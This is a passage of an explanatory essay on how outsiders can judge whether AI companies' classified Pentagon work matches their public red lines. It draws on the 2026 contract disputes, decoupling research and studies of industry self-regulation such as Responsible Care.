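# How outsiders can tell whether AI companies' defense work matches their public commitments

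## Commitments, contracts and the kinds of gap between them

Companies that build large AI models publish rules for their use, including some on war and surveillance. These companies now also sell to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Much of that work is secret, so journalists, voters and employees on other teams have to judge from incomplete information whether it follows the rules.

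On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it named three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". OpenAI included two paragraphs of the contract in that post and, after heavy criticism, published two more clauses on March 2, but it kept the rest private. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reported that Katrina Mulligan, the company's national security chief, told a questioner on X that she had no obligation to share contract language. In September, The Intercept published documents it had obtained by suing the government. According to its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), they included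 the February 27 amendment, but the government had blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight". Members of Congress seem to know little more. Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July that the Pentagon had given no details of its AI contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems.

So people relied on circumstantial evidence. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because Anthropic insisted on two of the same three limits. *All Lawful Use*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that observers therefore inferred OpenAI's safeguards had to be weaker, perhaps ineffective. OpenAI answered that its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's had been, because it runs its models only from the cloud, keeps control of its filters and has its own security-cleared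 staff involved. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the full text.

### The terms

A stated commitment is a company's public statement about which uses of its technology it will or will not allow. It can be a page of principles, a blog post or a chief executive's remark on X. A usage policy is more detailed and sets out a developer's rules for what customers may do with its models. A red line is a use the company says it will not allow, such as mass domestic surveillance. Government customers often negotiate their own terms, so the usage policy on a company's website may not be the one that binds the military. Anthropic, for example, loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the appeals court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude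 Supply Label* (2026).

A gap, then, is a difference between a stated commitment and what the company does or allows.

In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This language lets the government use a system for anything the law permits. A company's stricter rule then limits the government only if the contract preserves it. The law can permit a lot, and Warren points out that no US law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare.

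On May 1, 2026, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would supply AI for classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI, the maker of Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. These networks are at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's ratings for systems that hold secret and still more sensitive data. They are closed to anyone without a clearance, so even most of a developer's employees cannot see what soldiers and analysts ask its model there.

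An integrator is a firm that supplies another company's model to the government inside its own product. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, did this with Claude until it pulled the models from Pentagon platforms, as WinBuzzer reported in *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). The government's contract is then with the integrator, and the developer may not be a party to it.

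An Other Transaction agreement is a US defense contract made outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules. Many clauses in an ordinary federal contract are standard, so outsiders can look them up. The parties to an Other Transaction agreement write more of their own clauses, so outsiders have to guess at more of the terms. OpenAI's 2025 award to build prototypes was one of these agreements. That July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million.

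Nearly all technology in this field is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The Intercept notes that Nvidia, whose processors helped Anthropic and OpenAI grow, also made the chips inside fully autonomous drones that the New York Times described in August 2026.

### Six kinds of gap

Six rather different situations count as gaps, and evidence that would expose one of them can be useless for another.

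The simplest kind of gap is a breach, in which a company does something its current rules forbid or lets a customer do it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry after it found evidence supporting press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians, which its terms prohibit. The customer broke the rule in that case, and a breach can happen without anyone at the company wanting it.

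A company can also change its policy to fit the work. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, Google dropped its own ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025, and both companies now hold Pentagon contracts. A company is not in breach after such a change, so outsiders who compare its current policy with its current contracts will miss the change unless they also have a copy of the old policy.

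Wording can also permit what it seems to forbid. One of OpenAI's published clauses bars the "intentional" use of its system for domestic surveillance. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the qualifier would let the military do largely what it wanted and later claim it was an accident.

Defense work can go through a firm that a developer's rule does not bind. For example, a developer might forbid targeting, but an integrator whose customers never accepted the developer's terms could build a targeting tool around the model. Palantir's use of Claude shows that this route exists, but WinBuzzer's report is not evidence that anyone at Palantir ignored Anthropic's rules.

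Some rules are clear, sincere and in force, but nobody can enforce them. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. According to The Intercept, he did not know. A company cannot enforce a rule about how a customer uses its model if it cannot find out how the customer used it.

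The last kind is the reverse gap, where a company is more restrained than it says. Good examples are scarce, perhaps because nobody sues or leaks to prove restraint. The nearest one comes from The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), about a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording and that the signed contract does not include it. If so, OpenAI refused the Pentagon's request and didn't disclose this until a reporter asked. The example is imperfect, though, because OpenAI had said in February that it would not remove key safeguards for national security work, so one would expect it to refuse the clause.

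### Gaps, lies and changes of policy

A company's commitments and contracts can differ without the company lying, that is, saying something it believes is false in order to mislead. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, offered The Intercept two readings of OpenAI's contract. One is that OpenAI understands its red lines are fake and wrote the contract for public relations cover, which he thought would be dishonest. The other is that OpenAI and the Pentagon understand the contract differently, which he attributed to unskilled negotiating. The wording would be the same in either case, so reading the complete contract would not by itself show which is right.

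Outsiders can sometimes show that a public statement was false, but they need internal evidence, such as drafts, messages or testimony, to show whether the speaker knew it. An X user asked Mulligan whether the contract would let the Pentagon gather or analyze commercially available data at scale, and she replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that describes the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data. Her answer was wrong, but the report doesn't show whether she knew that.

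A company also conceals nothing if it changes its policy openly, by announcing and dating the new rule before it signs the contract. People may fairly call the change a broken promise, and staff who joined under the old rule may feel cheated, but they know what the policy is. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory, resigned over its current military contracts. She was objecting to known contracts rather than exposing hidden ones.

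Concealment begins when a company hides the change or denies it. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use without announcing it. The Intercept noticed, and the company then said it wanted rules that were easier to remember and apply. Google announced its change in a blog post, but Alex Turner recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". That would be accurate if Hassabis meant since February 2025, but plainly inaccurate if he meant since 2018.

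### The sequence of events since 2018

Any comparison of promises and contracts therefore depends heavily on dates. Most of the important ones fall in 2026, when the demand for "any lawful use" terms led to a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk. A district judge found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). An appeals court then upheld a parallel designation made under a different law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon meanwhile continued removing Claude (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

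| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google publishes AI principles that rule out weapons, after staff protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone video |
| January 25, 2023 | The Pentagon issues a revised directive on autonomous weapons, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes its ban on "military and warfare" uses |
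| August 1, 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force, with purely military systems outside its scope |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge against weapons and surveillance work |
| July 14, 2025 | CDAO announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| September 2025 | Microsoft disables some services for an Israeli defense ministry unit |
| January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
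| February 2026 | xAI agrees to supply Grok for classified systems |
| February 26, 2026 | Anthropic refuses "all lawful uses" terms |
| February 27, 2026 | OpenAI signs its agreement for classified networks |
| March 3, 2026 | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply chain risk, by Bot Mutiny's account of the court opinion |
| May 1, 2026 | The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with eight companies |
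| August 27, 2026 | District Judge Rita Lin rules for Anthropic |
| September 8, 2026 | The Intercept publishes its findings from more than 400 pages of contract papers |
| September 25, 2026 | The appeals court rules against Anthropic, 2–1 |
| October 21, 2026 | Biddle reports Liguori's resignation |

### Who has to disclose what

The law requires companies to publish very little of this. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the developers and users of AI systems, but Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work.

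The law's reasons for the military exclusion are in *Recital 24*, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu. It cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, and the view that public international law is the better framework for military AI. The exclusion applies only to systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A system comes back under the Act if someone also uses it for civilian or police purposes, so the Act covers a dual-use chatbot sold in Europe but not a version for armies alone. This boundary is hard to draw in practice. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* discusses the difficulty of telling national security, which is outside the Act, from public security, which is not.

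The US government may classify defense work, and people with clearances can go to prison for revealing it. Anyone may request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold classified material and companies' confidential business information. The Pentagon cited both grounds when it redacted parts of the contract papers The Intercept obtained. The Act gives no one a right to OpenAI's or Google's own files. Congress has more power to request information, but it does not always get answers. Warren, who had already written in March, requested the full text of all eight May agreements by July 20, 2026. Senator Warner's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 9 was "conspicuously silent" on governance.

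A gap in the public record is therefore weak evidence of what a contract says. Outsiders could see the same redaction whether the contract strictly prohibited surveillance or freely allowed it, and the company may not have chosen what was redacted.

### The companies' case for defense work and for secrecy

OpenAI argues that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. It also holds that AI will bring new risks, that the people defending the country should have the best tools to meet them, and that the only good path requires close cooperation between AI developers and the democratic process. It says it waited to take classified work until it thought its safeguards were ready. It also says that other labs, which it does not name, have reduced their guardrails and rely mainly on usage policies, and argues that a supplier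 with technical controls is therefore safer. OpenAI also wanted to calm the quarrel between the Pentagon and the labs, and asked the government to offer every lab the same terms.

Oracle (2026) makes the case more briefly. It says warfighters "require the most advanced AI capabilities to address emerging threats", and it offers them openness and a choice of technology. The Pentagon also likes having a choice, because using several suppliers keeps it from depending on one. Anthropic does not dispute the general case. Its disagreement with the Pentagon was about two uses, and after its August court victory a spokesperson said the company wanted to work with the government "to harness AI for our national security".

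A different objection is that companies should have no say over how an elected government's armed forces operate. Even Heidy Khlaaf, a severe critic of these contracts, has raised it. Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations had the power to decide matters of warfare that are obligations of states. On that view, a company's strict red line is a problem even if the company keeps to it.

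The companies have said much less about secrecy. The government's two grounds for it are military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An enemy who knew which requests a model refuses, or which missions rely on it, could plan around that, and a competitor would like to see the prices and the technical work promised. OpenAI offers a partial substitute for publication. It says that because it runs the models itself, it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but everyone else has to trust its result. The grounds for secrecy also fit some parts of a contract better than others. A list of missions may well need protecting, but a sentence that forbids spying on Americans is much harder to call a military secret, and OpenAI published several such sentences within days of signing.

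## Why organizations say one thing and do another

Sociologists were studying gaps between official rules and daily work decades before AI companies set red lines. Their explanations are useful to outsiders because each one implies different evidence. For example, outsiders can look for concealment if they suspect deceit, or for managers who contradict one another if they suspect confusion.

### Meyer and Rowan's argument

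Most of this research goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which separates an organization's formal structure (its departments, job titles, programs and written policies) from what its people do. They thought much of this structure exists because society expects it, whereas earlier theorists mostly assumed that organizations build it to coordinate work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan called these expectations "myths", meaning that people take them for granted whether or not they work. A company puts up No Smoking signs to avoid looking negligent, even if nobody enforces them. It may also pay for econometric forecasts that nobody reads, because having them reassures investors and customers, and Meyer and Rowan mention Defense Department contractors as an example.

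Ceremonial conformity means adopting a structure because outsiders expect it, without changing the work. It brings money and trust and makes the organization more likely to survive, even if the structure does nothing for efficiency. For example, the government may pay a large defense contractor for following the agreed procedures even if the product is ineffective.

But the expected structure gets in the way of the work. General rules fit particular jobs badly, ceremony costs money, and different parts of society expect incompatible things. An organization could refuse to conform, cut itself off from outsiders, admit the mismatch or promise reform, but each of these would lose it support. So it keeps both the structure and the work but loosens the connection between them, which is called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and don't look closely. Goals become vague ("Hospitals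 treat, not cure, patients"), and data on results disappear.

Inspections would expose the gap between what an organization says and what it does, so the organization keeps them few and ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies go along with this, accepting credentials at face value because that is a more stable arrangement than checking. None of this requires anyone to lie. People assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan insist that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent", since the same people often work hard behind the scenes to get good results.

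They expected decoupling where outsiders struggle to judge the product. It is much easier to inspect a car than to judge what a school has done for a graduate. Classified AI is an unusual case because the Pentagon can test whether a model does what it ordered, while the public can only read the developer's policy. The two audiences also want different things, as the quarrel over "any lawful use" terms showed. A developer in that position has good reason to do the work the Pentagon wants while publishing a policy that satisfies the public.

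If Meyer and Rowan are right, outsiders should see AI developers publishing similar principles while doing very different military work. They should also see vague goals, plenty of procedure and few results, and officials who rarely ask to inspect anything. Senator Warren's demands for the full contracts don't fit that last prediction. The 1977 article presents a theory, illustrated mostly with examples from schools and hospitals, and ends with hypotheses for others to test.

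Officials who demand a policy may want only the appearance of one. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) challenges the usual assumption that they want more than that. For example, a Pentagon negotiator could accept a contract clause against domestic surveillance only for the sake of press coverage, and neither party would expect it to change anything.

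### Rules that people follow without reaching the goal

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish two forms of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). The familiar form is policy-practice decoupling, in which an organization has a rule and people don't follow it. The Israeli defense ministry unit's apparent breach of Microsoft's terms is an example.

Means-ends decoupling occurs when people carry out a policy but it doesn't achieve its intended result. For example, a developer might promise that a human will approve every strike its model recommends, and an air force might keep that promise. If the approving officer has ten seconds per target and sees only the model's own summary, an auditor who counts signatures will find full compliance even though the officer controls very little.

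Bromley and Powell thought this form of decoupling was becoming more common because outsiders now demand proof that organizations follow their rules. They expected it to make organizations more complicated, keep them constantly reforming and divert resources from their main goals. An outsider would therefore see new oversight offices and frequent policy revisions, but little information about whether they had prevented any harm. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who regarded new units for dealing with outside auditors as a first sign of decoupling. They also interviewed the leaders of 200 charities around San Francisco. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing their first, but the documents they called strategic plans varied greatly. Two AI companies that both report having "safeguards" could likewise mean very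 different things.

Pressing for stricter rules can make things worse. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, calls a field opaque when observers have trouble seeing what people do, tracing effects to causes and measuring results. He was writing about environmental and fair-trade labels, but classified AI fits all three parts of the definition. Rule-makers in such fields worry about cheating, so they write concrete, uniform rules with strong incentives. Those rules suit complicated situations badly and leave people little room for judgment, so people may follow them more closely but achieve less of what the rules were meant to do. For example, a rule that a model may run only on its developer's servers is fairly easy to verify, but the military could still act on the model's output anywhere. Wijen's argument is conceptual, and the evidence he cites on whether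 environmental and fair-trade labels improve outcomes is mixed.

### Faking it or muddling through

Meyer and Rowan described organizations that keep their formal rules separate from their actual work because it suits them. Later researchers went further and described executives who deceive on purpose. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, found that some gaps between policy and practice had a more ordinary cause. They studied 17 multinational companies in seven industries, matched in pairs and threes. Each group had at least one company that carried out its social responsibility policy and at least one that mostly didn't. Between 2005 and 2007 they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners and regulators.

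Three companies were faking social responsibility, which the researchers call evasive decoupling. One outsider called a mining company's good works "just a lot of blah-blah". All three companies could hide what they did, and their managers saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk. Their social responsibility units belonged to the communications or corporate relations department.

Another three companies were muddling through. Their managers disagreed about what the policy meant, outsiders made conflicting demands, and local units acted independently. Head office staff weren't trying to deceive anyone, and they sometimes knew less than their critics did. An environmental campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China said its head office staff didn't have enough information about conditions there.

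Secrecy alone did not produce a gap between policy and practice. Two food companies, which the researchers call Edible and Consumption, could both easily have hidden bad practice, but only Edible carried out its policy, apparently because its managers expected it to bring in business.

Faking at an AI company would likely show up as a smooth, consistent message from the communications staff and little access for anyone else. Muddle would likely show up as executives giving incompatible answers and rules that apply to one product but not to a similar one. The two extra clauses OpenAI published after criticism could fit either account, since the company may have been fixing a real gap in its contract or only responding to bad press.

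The study included only 17 companies, and executives with the most to hide had the least reason to grant interviews. By the study's own measure, the two patterns covered a bit over half of the decoupling (0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). Lack of capacity can also cause decoupling. Bromley and colleagues attribute unused policies to a lack of "will or capacity", and a developer that can't see a classified network may want to enforce its policies there but lack the means.

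### Gaps that close, and policies nobody writes

A gap can also be temporary. Crilly and colleagues studied a company they call Capital, which showed signs of carrying out its policy but had a mediocre record. It had adopted the policy only in 2004, after the other companies in the study, and later ratings suggested that it was catching up.

In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied how a government agency in a post-communist country distributed public funds between 2004 and 2008. The agency had adopted a formal method for dividing the money, but at first this was for show and it went on deciding in the old way. It still needed staff who could operate the method, and the new staff believed in it. As they gained numbers and influence, the agency began using the method in earnest. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, who cover this study among 60 articles on decoupling in *From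 Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (2022), infer from it that the ideology of an organization's leaders affects whether a gap between policy and practice lasts.

An AI company might create a military review team for public relations, but if it hired people who took the job seriously and then promoted them, the gap between its commitments and its defense work could shrink over the years. A contract from the team's first month would therefore be a poor guide to its third year. The gap might also widen, with the people who believed in the work resigning.

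Research on decoupling has usually assumed that outsiders can't see the work, though the three companies that muddled through were in industries that outsiders knew well. In *Decoupling in a Different Way*, Desai (2026) argues that when outsiders can see the work, organizations may do something without writing the policy that would support it, because a written policy raises expectations and makes the practice harder to drop. He tested this with data on community policing at police agencies across the United States. Agencies that practiced it more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the link was weaker where they faced competing pressures. He found no support for the idea that powerful outsiders could push agencies into writing policies faster as the practice spread.

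Desai's argument predicts that AI companies will leave some of the restrictions they follow out of their public commitments. A developer's public chatbot might refuse to help with surveillance, which anyone can test, while its usage policy doesn't mention surveillance so that the company can change its mind. This would be a reverse gap, in which practice is stricter than policy. An outsider who reads only policies would rank this developer below a rival with a strict policy and no controls. The argument applies much less to classified work, where outsiders can't see what companies do.

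### Cheap talk, costly signals and lawful silence

A signal is anything an outsider can observe that bears on whether there is a gap between a company's public commitments and its defense work. Its value depends on how much more often it appears when there is a gap than when there is none. Vivid or alarming evidence can be nearly worthless if it appears about as often in both cases.

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that are free to make, bind nobody and can't be checked. Companies that don't carry out their policies can make such statements as easily as companies that do. All 17 companies studied by Crilly and colleagues had published an ethical code, mentioned social benefit in their mission statements and reported on their social performance. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge of responsible business, and the one that hadn't was among those that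 carried out their policies best. The researchers chose only companies that professed such policies, so the sample can't show how common codes are in general, but within it, having a code didn't distinguish the companies that followed through from those that didn't.

AI principles may also improve a company's reputation without constraining what it does. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses the term ethics-washing for cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026), a study of Chinese companies, attributes misleading AI claims partly to outsiders' limited ability to assess the technology.

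A costly signal is one that is harder to send for a company whose actions don't match its words than for one whose actions do. Expense alone doesn't make a signal credible, because any rich company can afford a glossy report. Letting independent experts inspect daily operations is a better signal, since inspection hurts only companies with something to find. Tying managers' pay to a policy is another, but it is imperfect, since Edible carried out its policy without linking most managers' bonuses to it. Certificates can mislead. Wijen notes the argument that voluntary labels attract poor performers, who have the most to gain from looking good.

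The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused "all lawful uses" terms in February 2026. A company indifferent to its red lines would have had little reason to accept that. But the refusal is evidence of what Anthropic wanted at the time, not of whether it could detect a breach. Any goodwill it won with other customers would also have offset some of the harm from the label.

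A company's silence can also be evidence, but only if honest companies are free to speak. If restaurants may post their hygiene grades and one doesn't, diners reasonably suspect a bad grade, because a restaurant with a good one would gain by posting it. The same inference fails for classified contracts. Silence is somewhat stronger evidence when a company could lawfully publish the information. After OpenAI released several contract clauses, a rival that called the same kind of clause unpublishable would owe people an explanation, although the Pentagon may not have given every company the same permission.

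### An example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose 1,000 companies have made commitments about military use, and 300 of them do defense work that doesn't match those commitments. Before considering other evidence, the chance of a mismatch at any one company is 30%.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies have a gap between their public commitments and their defense work. If 90% of those companies and 95% of the other 700 issue a statement saying they keep their commitments, 270 of the 935 companies that issue one have a gap. The statement therefore lowers the chance that a company has a gap from 30% to about 29%.

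Next, suppose an outsider searches the public contract records and finds nothing. This happens for 85% of companies with a gap and 95% of those without, partly because some companies without a gap do no defense work. Finding nothing therefore slightly lowers the chance of a gap, from 30% to about 28%.

Finally, suppose a company's contract comes out, someone authenticates it, and the promised ban isn't there. This example assumes that contracts come out equally often for companies with and without a gap. It also assumes that the ban is missing from 40% of contracts where there is a gap, since many gaps come from loose wording or weak enforcement instead, and from 4% where there is no gap, perhaps because the ban is in another document. That gives 120 companies with a gap and 28 without, so the chance of a gap rises from 30% to about 81%.

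The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, and it alone determines how much the evidence changes the odds. The starting odds of a gap are 3 to 7. Multiplying by the contract's ratio of 10 gives 30 to 7, which is again about 81%.

| Signal (invented figures) | Seen if there is a gap | Seen if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
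| Reassuring statement | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 29% |
| No public contract record | 85% | 95% | 0.89 | 28% |
| Authenticated contract without the promised ban | 40% | 4% | 10 | 81% |
| Authenticated contract with the promised ban | 60% | 96% | 0.63 | 21% |

Even when the contract includes the ban, the chance of a gap drops only to 21% (last row), because a company can still fail to enforce it.

Repeating a reassuring statement adds almost no evidence. Applying the statement's ratio once for each of ten such statements would cut the chance of a gap to 20%, but this treats them as independent, and ten posts from one press office are closer to one statement. The starting chance matters a good deal more. If only 10% of companies had a gap, the contract without the ban would raise the chance to 53%.

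The result is most sensitive to the 4%, the share of companies without a gap whose contracts would still lack the ban. The true figure could be higher, because a leaker may hand over a single amendment and the ban could easily be in the main agreement. If it were 20%, the same document would raise the chance of a gap from 30% to only 46%.

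## What studies of other industries found about pledges and audits

The percentages in that example were made up, but researchers have measured real ones in industries where what companies do leaves a record. They can compare the number of shares a company buys back, or the amount of chemicals a factory releases, with what the company announced.

### Pay plans and share buybacks

Between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, many large American companies adopted long-term incentive plans, which reward executives only if the company meets profit targets over three to six years. Investors liked the idea that chief executives would have to earn their pay. But executives receive nothing under a plan until the board grants awards. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that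 a substantial number adopted a plan but made little or no use of it. In later work, they reported that boards had granted no shares under 54% of the plans.

Unused plans were more common at companies with powerful chief executives and at companies that had been doing badly. Early adopters were more likely to be sincere, while later ones may mainly have wanted to look respectable. By that logic, an AI company that limited its military work before its rivals did deserves more credit than one that copied them, but only a little more, because Google was early too and still dropped its weapons pledge.

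Investors rewarded companies for announcing plans whether or not the companies later used them. *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examined share prices around 197 announcements of new plans, of which companies later used 95 and left 102 unused. Over the two days up to the mailing of the announcement, share prices rose 1.85% more than expected for the plans that were later used and 2.13% for those that weren't. A year later, the gains were still 1.59% and 1.96%. For unused plans, the two-day gain was 2.83% if the company explained that the plan would align its executives' interests with those of shareholders, and 1.37% if it didn't. One earlier study by other researchers found no significant price rise, possibly because it included smaller companies.

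Announcing a plan also seems to have reduced the pressure on companies. Those that announced a plan but didn't use it were less likely over the next three years to split the jobs of chief executive and board chair, or to raise the proportion of outside directors. This is an awkward result for people who campaign for AI companies to publish red lines, since a published pledge may satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded an inspection. That effect isn't inevitable, since the first extracts from OpenAI's Pentagon contract didn't satisfy its critics.

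Share buybacks show a similar pattern. A company's board announces that it will buy back a certain number of the company's shares, which investors usually welcome, but the plan doesn't say when. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, examined 544 such plans, adopted by 412 large and medium-sized US companies between September 1986 and December 1990, and followed each plan for five years. In an average year with a plan open, a company bought only 9% of the shares it could have bought under the plan.

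Companies bought less if the chief executive had more power over the board, if their directors also sat on the boards of companies that hadn't followed through, or if they had previously left a pay plan unused. These effects are statistically solid but small. When the chief executive's power was one standard deviation higher, purchases were about 0.4 percentage points lower, compared with that average of 9%. An outsider who knew these facts about a company would still be a poor judge of whether it would carry out its plan.

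The 9% isn't a rate of broken promises either, because a buyback plan gives the company permission to buy, and it may have a good reason not to, such as a lawsuit or a price war. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events are more or less random and so can't explain why companies with powerful chief executives bought less.

Companies with more of their stock held by pension funds, banks and other institutions carried out less of their plans. Investors' reactions to announcements also shifted over time. According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), share prices fell on buyback announcements until the mid-1980s and rose on them afterwards, as beliefs about good corporate practice changed.

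### The chemical industry's pledge

Responsible Care is closer to what AI companies do, because it was a public promise to behave better than the law required. The American chemical industry's trade association created the program in 1989 and made every member adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

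The codes set out what companies should do, but not what they should achieve. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

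King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the reports that larger American factories must file each year with the Environmental Protection Agency on how much they release of a long list of toxic chemicals. They included 246 of these chemicals and gave more weight to the more dangerous ones. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate for a plant of its size and type.

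The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and their scores then improved more slowly than those of non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying the program did harm. They were more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement.

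The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period. A member could therefore have published an accurate chart of its falling emissions, and anyone who saw only that chart would have credited the pledge. King and Lenox could tell otherwise because most of the roughly 1,500 companies in their data hadn't joined. Outsiders who study AI developers have no such comparison group, since the leading developers all publish rules for the use of their models.

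The study has weaknesses. The emissions figures came from the plants themselves, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. King and Lenox also had to estimate the size of many plants in earlier years, and their models explained only a small part of the differences in how fast companies improved.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought the method had more serious problems. Companies choose whether to join, and they might join because they expect trouble cutting pollution or because they were about to cut it anyway. Either would distort a comparison with non-members. King and Lenox's fixed-effects test allowed for this, but it relied on the few plants whose membership changed, and on production figures that plants reported very inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might have entered 0.8, 8 or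 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of joining the program from the reasons for joining, they used the circumstances of a company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less, so all its plants are more likely to be in the program. But the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The method assumes that plants in the same company don't pass cleaner technology to one another, which they checked statistically.

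On average, they found no reduction in pollution that they could credit to the program. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants had 7–9% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants outside it. This pollution was falling by about 6% a year across all the plants, so joining would have canceled roughly a year of progress. A small group of plants did pollute less because of the program, but a much larger group polluted more. The two studies differ in method and partly in their findings on harm, but neither found that the pledge reduced members' pollution.

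In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the industry's Responsible Care program replied that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security program required third-party verification. He added that a world summit in Johannesburg had formally recognized Responsible Care as a leading initiative. The first point is fair, because both studies cover the years before the changes. The summit's praise is much weaker evidence, since nothing suggests that the delegates had measured emissions.

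Some industry pledges do seem to work. King and Lenox discuss research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear companies, had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than the chemical association, and they competed less with one another. A regulator also backed it. Twice, the institute gave its private assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox concluded that a pledge may need penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people independent of the industry who can see what its members are doing.

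### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An outside check may be of little use if the inspected company hires the inspector. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chooses and pays. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

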